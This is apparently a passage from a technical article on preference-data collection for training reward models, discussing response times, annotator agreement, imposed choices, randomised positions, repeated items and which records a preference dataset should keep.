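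Even with a simpler procedure, differences in reading speed would hide a half-second difference in decision time, because two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

Agreement between annotators worked better. MultiPref has four judgements of each comparison, and ranking comparisons by how much the four agreed raised the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But collecting four judgements costs more than recording a time, and annotators who share a bias towards longer answers will also agree, so the method would treat that bias as a strong preference.

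### Changing what people choose and see

Response times are measured on choices the person makes freely, and those choices depend on her tastes, her habits and what she has learned. Experimenters can design tasks that remove some of these dependencies.

#### Imposed choices

Letting a computer choose on randomly selected rounds separates the effect of past choices from differences in taste. In an earlier example, a group with fixed but opposite tastes repeated its choices as often as a group that valued A and B equally and had φ = 1.5. Suppose the computer imposes A or B at random before a free choice. In the group with fixed tastes, the free choice will match the imposed one 50% of the time. In the perseverating group, it will match 82% of the time if imposed choices affect the next choice as much as free ones do. The method also works when tastes drift, because the computer's choices don't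 depend on them.

A participant can still learn from an imposed choice if she sees its outcome, so learning and repetition remain mixed unless the experimenter hides the outcome or makes it uninformative. An imposed choice may also leave a weaker trace than a choice of her own, as Sugawara and Katahira suspected in Niv's data. If free choices matched imposed ones 68% of the time, the perseveration weight φ could be 0.75, or it could be 1.5 if imposed choices count half as much as free ones. Balancing people's own past choices, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose in their four-option task, avoids this ambiguity.

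#### Feedback on options not taken

In an ordinary bandit task, a person learns about an option only by choosing it. If she sees what every option paid on every round, she can't learn more by trying one, so a choice of a low-valued option can't be directed exploration. This separates curiosity from error, but it does so by removing the curiosity, which a researcher may want to measure.

Full feedback does not separate perseveration from confirmation bias, and it can make a biased learner repeat her choices even more, as in the earlier example of two equally good options. It also lets people learn how much better an option is than its partner, so the values they learn may not carry over to new pairings.

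#### Randomised positions

Randomising which side each answer appears on keeps a bias towards the left from favouring one answer. In a bandit task, it also helps separate repeated key presses from repeated choices of the same picture. If picture A always appears on the left, someone who keeps pressing the left key looks the same as someone who keeps choosing A. If the sides vary at random, a habit of pressing left no longer favours A, but a habit of choosing A still looks the same as liking it. The order of questions can also bias the results. If every annotator judges medical questions last, the effect of tiredness will look like a property of medical questions. Shuffling the questions prevents this. Neither kind of shuffling affects a bias towards a feature of the answer itself, such as its length.

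#### Repeated items

Asking people the same question twice separates random error from stable disagreement between them. A consistent bias persists when the question is repeated, because someone who always favours the longer answer will favour it again.

People may also repeat an earlier answer because they remember it, which makes their choices look less noisy than they are. Suppose people choosing between two options pick the one they generally prefer 80% of the time. Without memory, their second answer would match their first 68% of the time. If they remember and repeat a quarter of their earlier answers, agreement rises to 76%, and a researcher who ignores memory will infer that they pick the option they prefer 86% of the time. A longer gap between the two judgements reduces the effect of memory but gives tastes more time to change.

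### What a preference dataset should record

Developers can't recover most of this information after collecting the labels. Five kinds of record would let researchers test for the causes of choice that the plain Bradley–Terry model leaves out:

| Record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator | Disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person |
| The order of each annotator's judgements | Preferences from repetition, tiredness and drifting standards |
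| The position of each answer on the screen | Preferences from a bias towards one side |
| When the answers appeared and when the annotator chose | Strong preferences from weak ones |
| Some repeated comparisons, marked as repeats | Random error from stable preferences |

Several of these are useful only in combination. Without annotator codes, for example, a short response time could reflect a fast annotator or an easy comparison, which is the confusion that *ResponseRank* tries to avoid. The annotation software should also record the time of the choice before it asks for ratings or reasons, so that response times exclude the extra work that may have spoiled them in MultiPref. A few judgements of single answers, as in Fang and colleagues' two-threshold method, would supply the zero point that comparisons lack.

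Repeats are the only item on the list that takes up much of the annotators' time, and the number needed depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose 200 annotators make 500 judgements each, 5,000 of the 100,000 judgements are repeats, and annotators give the same answer on 68% of the repeats. The 95% interval for the whole dataset is about plus or minus 1.3 points, which is narrow enough to estimate the overall noise. For a single annotator with 25 repeats, it is about plus or minus 18 points, too wide to tell a careful person from a careless one. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 330 repeats per annotator, two thirds of their judgements.
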